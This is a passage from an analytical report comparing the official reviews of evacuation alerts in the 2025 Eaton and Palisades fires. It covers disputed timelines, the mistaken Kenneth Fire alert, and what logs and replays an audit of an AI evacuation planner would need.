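McChrystal Group said its review was not an investigation and did not determine legal liability. *The Eaton Fire* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that several city agencies declined to be interviewed. Their refusal limits what the review can show about the Palisades Fire.

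#### Citygate

Citygate concluded that commanders could not reasonably have ordered people out of west Altadena sooner. Its investigators interviewed 14 officials and checked their accounts against phone records, dispatch logs, alert records and satellite maps. They found that commanders could not see the fire in the canyons and began choosing zones in west Altadena once they heard the 2:18 report. The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) summarised this as no misconduct or delay in the decisions.

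The detailed records are a strength. But the department under review requested the investigation, the county's lawyers commissioned it, and its working papers are confidential. The county also has a legal interest in the findings. Firehouse's *Arc from Tower Sparked Deadly '25 Eaton Fire, Probe Shows* reports that the electricity company Southern California Edison has sued the county over the county's part in the fire's toll, citing the delayed alerts. None of this makes Citygate wrong, but outsiders can't check the evidence it didn't publish.

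#### Fire Safety Research Institute

The institute first built a timeline from radio recordings, images, weather reports and witness statements (UL Research Institutes' *Southern California Fires Timeline Report Released*), then analysed it in a second, 724-page report. According to the Los Angeles Times, the second report found that nobody working on the Eaton Fire heard about the paramedics' sighting, because the crew had not been assigned to that fire. The report doesn't explain why. Once commanders learned of fire in west Altadena, they took over an hour to order an evacuation.

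The institute also found that the county fire department never formally organised evacuations within the command. Citygate's timeline shows that at 7:35 p.m. the operations chief asked for a law-enforcement branch to handle them. In the Palisades, the first commanders had little experience of large fires and set up their command post in the fire's path, on a major evacuation route.

#### State Auditor

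The auditor compared alert times with the fire's position and found that, in the Eaton Fire, nine groups of zones got phone alerts only when the fire was within half a mile or had already reached them. All 19 deaths occurred in those groups, including the one outside west Altadena. A tenth area, in central Altadena, never got a phone alert. The county blamed a system issue and said that residents could have seen the evacuation order on social media or in an app.

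Half a mile is a lenient test, because a fire moving at 4 miles an hour covers it in seven and a half minutes. An alert could pass and still give a family only ten minutes before the fire arrives.

The auditor did not establish that late or missing alerts caused any death. The pattern is striking, but a fast, intense fire can both delay alerts and kill more people. To separate the effect of the alerts from that of the fire, investigators would need to know how many people lived in each zone, whether each victim got an alert, and whether that person could have left without help. Most of the 31 people who died were over 50 or may have had a disability. That suggests an earlier alert might have helped most by giving relatives and carers time to reach them, though many people in any community are over 50.

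#### The attorney general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a civil-rights investigation in February 2026 into possible disparities in the response to the Eaton Fire, especially in the timing of alerts and the allocation of crews (Los Angeles Times, *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations*, 2026). Bonta said that there was "indisputably a delayed emergency notification and evacuation of West Altadena" and that his office would ask why (CBS News, *Independent report finds that Eaton Fire evacuation orders were not delayed*). The investigation, which residents had pressed for, was still open in May 2026.

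Citygate found no sign that race, age or income had influenced the zone boundaries or the commanders' decisions. The response could still have been unequal, because a neighbourhood can get later warnings or fewer crews without anyone intending it. A test would compare how much warning different neighbourhoods got when fire approached them in similar conditions.

### Why the reviews disagree

Part of the disagreement is about when the fire "arrived". The same order, sent at 3:25 a.m., was either very late or comfortably early:

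| What counts as arrival in west Altadena | Time | The 3:25 a.m. order came |
|---|---|---|
| First emergency calls reporting fire | 10:50 p.m. | 275 minutes after |
| First confirmed burning building | 12:55 a.m. | 150 minutes after |
| Main fire front crosses Lake Avenue | 5:13 a.m. | 108 minutes before |

The fire department relies on the last row. But embers and fallen power lines started fires well ahead of the front, so residents could lose their houses hours before it arrived. The first confirmed burning building was on East Las Flores Drive, one of the streets where the front later crossed. Commanders also couldn't have known at 3:25 that the front would take until 5:13, which was partly luck.

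The first row may be unreliable, because McChrystal Group found that none of the locations in the early calls appeared in the state's record of damaged buildings. The callers may have been mistaken, or they may have seen burning trees or given the wrong address. The first confirmed burning building is the most reliable of the three measures, but it is only one address and can't represent all 13 zones.

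The reviews also differ on whose knowledge counts. Citygate mainly considers what had reached the commanders, while the institute also considers what their agencies had seen. The commanders may have acted reasonably on the reports they had, and the county may still have failed badly because the most important reports never reached them. Citygate's finding of "no failure" is therefore defensible only for the commanders' judgement, since getting crews' reports to the command post is also part of running an emergency.

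One factual disagreement is over whether dispatchers forwarded emergency calls from the fire area to the operations chief. Citygate says they began doing so at about 10:15 p.m. The institute says commanders could have known about the fire west of Lake Avenue, and acted sooner, if calls had gone to the chief. Both can be right only if dispatchers forwarded some calls and not others. A complete log of forwarded calls would settle the question.

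Finally, the reviews describe the same interval differently. Commanders heard the radio report at 2:18, and residents got the order 67 minutes later, at 3:25. The fire department says commanders acted "immediately", which may be true of when they started work, but the institute says the order took over an hour.

### The mistaken Kenneth Fire alert

The opposite error occurred on January 9, two days after these fires began. An evacuation alert for the Kenneth Fire, in the Woodland Hills district, went to millions of people, most of whom were in no danger. A software failure caused the error and has since been corrected, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *False wildfire alerts in LA blamed on software failure*.

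Emails obtained by ABC News show that county staff were already complaining to Genasys about the alert system within hours of the start of the Palisades Fire. McChrystal Group noted a gap in the county's switch to its new alert system, but said this didn't seem to have caused significant problems during the fires. Its review doesn't mention the mistaken alert, according to Audacy's *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*.

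An agency that measured only how late its alerts were would score the Kenneth alert as a success, because the people near the fire got it. The agency should also count the people who got an alert not meant for them. A system could hold any alert whose audience is much larger than the population of the chosen zones until a person confirms it. Confirmation would take seconds, but the check would catch a fault only if it came after the step that failed.

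The county also had a choice between the two errors. Although state guidelines recommend interrupting television and radio with evacuation orders, the county didn't do so in either fire, because such broadcasts can't target one neighbourhood and might cause confusion or panic. That decision was harder to justify in the Palisades, where it was daytime, than in Altadena at 3 a.m., when many people were asleep and some had no power.

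Checking that an alert has gone out doesn't involve this trade-off, because the check happens after sending and delays nobody. According to CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires*, the auditor recommended that the state's emergency office use a second source to confirm that local agencies have sent their alerts. The agencies have until June 2027 to carry out the auditor's recommendations.

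### What an audit of an automated system would need

An AI planner wouldn't remove these disputes, but it could leave better evidence. An auditor would need at least the four kinds described here.

#### The objective in force

Suppose an AI planner had recommended evacuating west Altadena last. If its approved objective was to minimise the total number of people exposed, it might have done exactly what the county board asked. If the board had also guaranteed every zone a minimum level of protection, the same recommendation might be a software fault. The auditor therefore needs to know the exact objective, weights and constraints the planner used that night, and who approved them and when. The current settings are not enough because they may have changed since.

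#### Every recommendation and override

The log should show each recommendation, when it appeared on the commander's screen, how long it went unanswered, and how she responded. Leaving a recommendation unanswered for 40 minutes has the same effect as overriding it for 40 minutes, but no override is recorded.

A disputed phone call shows how much such a log would help. Fire staff in the field recalled suggesting, shortly before midnight, that commanders evacuate the Altadena foothills as far west as La Cañada. The commanders didn't recall the suggestion. Citygate then found text messages, sent just after a six-minute call, that named two zones in Sierra Madre, on the other side of the fire, which were already under evacuation orders.

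McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) was amended to include the messages, and now says that they don't confirm a discussion of Altadena. The messages don't rule one out either, because two people can discuss more in six minutes than they put in a text. Citygate argues that the person in the field would have followed up if commanders had misunderstood. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence because the person in the field and the commanders were all dealing with burning houses that night. Other evidence included a photograph of a handwritten list of zones. If the request had gone through a planning system, investigators could have looked it up.

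#### Notice for each zone and group

For each zone, the auditor should calculate

$$\text{notice}_i = h_i - a_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{spare time}_i = h_i - a_i - c_i$$

where $h_i$ is when the hazard reached zone $i$, $a_i$ is when residents got the alert, and $c_i$ is how long they needed to get out. The agency has to define arrival before the fire, or it will be able to choose whichever definition makes it look best. For wildfire, the first confirmed burning building is a reasonable choice, with the main front reported separately. The auditor should repeat the calculation for people with access and functional needs, whose $c_i$ is longer, and compare neighbourhoods under whatever fairness rule the board has adopted.

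Residents can get an alert later than staff sent it, or not at all. McChrystal Group suggests that some people got none because of weak coverage in the mountains, power cuts at phone masts, or smoke. The log of sent alerts can therefore overstate how much warning people had by phone.

The auditor should also split the delay into steps. For west Altadena, the records give the following.

| Step | Minutes, from the first emergency call | Minutes, from the first confirmed burning building |
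|---|---|---|
| Until commanders heard that the fire was moving west | 208 | 83 |
| Until they had chosen the zones and passed them on | 42 | 42 |
| Until the alerts went out | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 275 | 150 |

By either count, more than half of the delay came before commanders heard the report that changed their minds. An instant alert system would have saved only 25 minutes, though that might have mattered a great deal to some residents.

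#### A replay using only what people knew then

A fair replay gives the planner the night's information in the order it arrived. Each report needs two times, one for when somebody saw the fire and one for when the report reached the command post. The replay has to exclude anything learned later, such as the time-stamped satellite maps that Citygate used to trace the fire, which commanders did not have that night.

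An auditor can learn more from three replays than from one. The first uses only what commanders knew, the second uses what any of the agencies knew, and the third uses the fire's true path. If $H$ is the number of people exposed under the best plan in each replay, then

$$H_{\text{actual}} - H_{\text{true}} = (H_{\text{actual}} - H_{\text{command}}) + (H_{\text{command}} - H_{\text{agencies}}) + (H_{\text{agencies}} - H_{\text{true}})$$

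The three differences measure poor judgement, poor communication and missing information. Suppose, using invented figures, that 400 people were exposed and the three replays put the number at 380, 150 and 100. Better judgement would then have protected 20 people, better communication another 230, and a perfect view of the fire another 50. Reviewers could fairly clear the commanders of poor judgement and still condemn the response as a whole.

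The replay should also test simple rules, such as warning the zones next to any area under an evacuation order. The county had no such policy in January 2025, though commanders sometimes did this. At 9:00 p.m. they ordered people out of zones immediately east of Lake Avenue. Under this rule, the zones just across the street would have got a warning at about the same time, more than six hours before their evacuation order. Commanders wouldn't have needed new information about the fire, and the warning would have told vulnerable residents to leave.

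That example only shows what the rule would have done on one terrible night, and the rule might not have triggered warnings in the zones further west. The auditor should also run the rule on windy nights when fires stayed small, and count the needless warnings. Otherwise, the plan that warns the most people will always look best in the replay.

### Which failures better software could have addressed

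| What went wrong | Could software have helped? | What else it would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of fire in west Altadena didn't reach commanders | Yes, by mapping calls and crew reports together | A working connection at the command post |
| Choosing zones and relaying them took 67 minutes | Yes | An official with clear authority to approve the order |
| A zone under an evacuation order got no phone alert | Yes, by comparing the list of orders with the alerts sent | Someone to send the missing alert |
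| Nobody could see the fire in the canyons | Partly | Frequent satellite images |
| Policies conflicted about who decides | No | A decision by the county |
| Deputies, vehicles and fire crews were short | No | Money and staff |
| Some homes had one road out, and it was burning | No | Another road, or a refuge |

The strongest case for using software is to collect reports. Between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m., crews were handling about 30 separate building fires, and a new request arrived every two minutes on average. The operations chief had to assign crews to each request, which left little time to notice a pattern. A program could have put every call on one map and flagged a cluster west of Lake Avenue. But the county's dispatch system was 38 years old, county agencies used platforms that didn't connect (Los Angeles County (2025)), and the command post lacked internet access. The program would also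 have missed the paramedics' sighting unless it collected reports from crews not assigned to the fire.

Predicting the fire's path would have been much harder. Citygate points out that the usual spread models don't work among buildings and need regular observations to correct them, which the grounded aircraft couldn't provide. Past fires would have been a poor guide too. Commanders had used Lake Avenue as their western boundary partly because a 1993 fire had moved east, and the land west of Eaton Canyon hadn't burned since the 1930s. A program trained on that history could easily have made the same mistake. A more useful program would have shown that nobody had seen the fire's western edge for hours and recommended warning the people below it in case the fire had moved.

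Software would also have done little about staff shortages. The emergency-management office had 37 staff for a county of more than 10 million, and the sheriff's department had over 900 vacancies. A better forecast wouldn't have helped the city's fire department, which already had a forecast of extreme weather when it left 28 available engines unstaffed before the Palisades Fire. The auditor found that the department had based this decision on perceived financial constraints instead of its own staffing criteria, though Canyon News reports that current fire officials dispute the role of the budget.

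Unclear authority could have made an AI planner less useful. If three agencies had received its recommendation at 1:00 a.m., each could have assumed that another would act on it. A trigger point, with a named official responsible for giving the order, would have solved that problem without any AI.

The county fire department has since adopted the satellite maps that Citygate used, begun buying a new dispatch system, and started testing another satellite service meant to track fires when aircraft can't fly. It could test the new dispatch system by replaying the emergency calls from the night of January 7 in order and checking how long before 2:18 a.m. the system first flags west Altadena.
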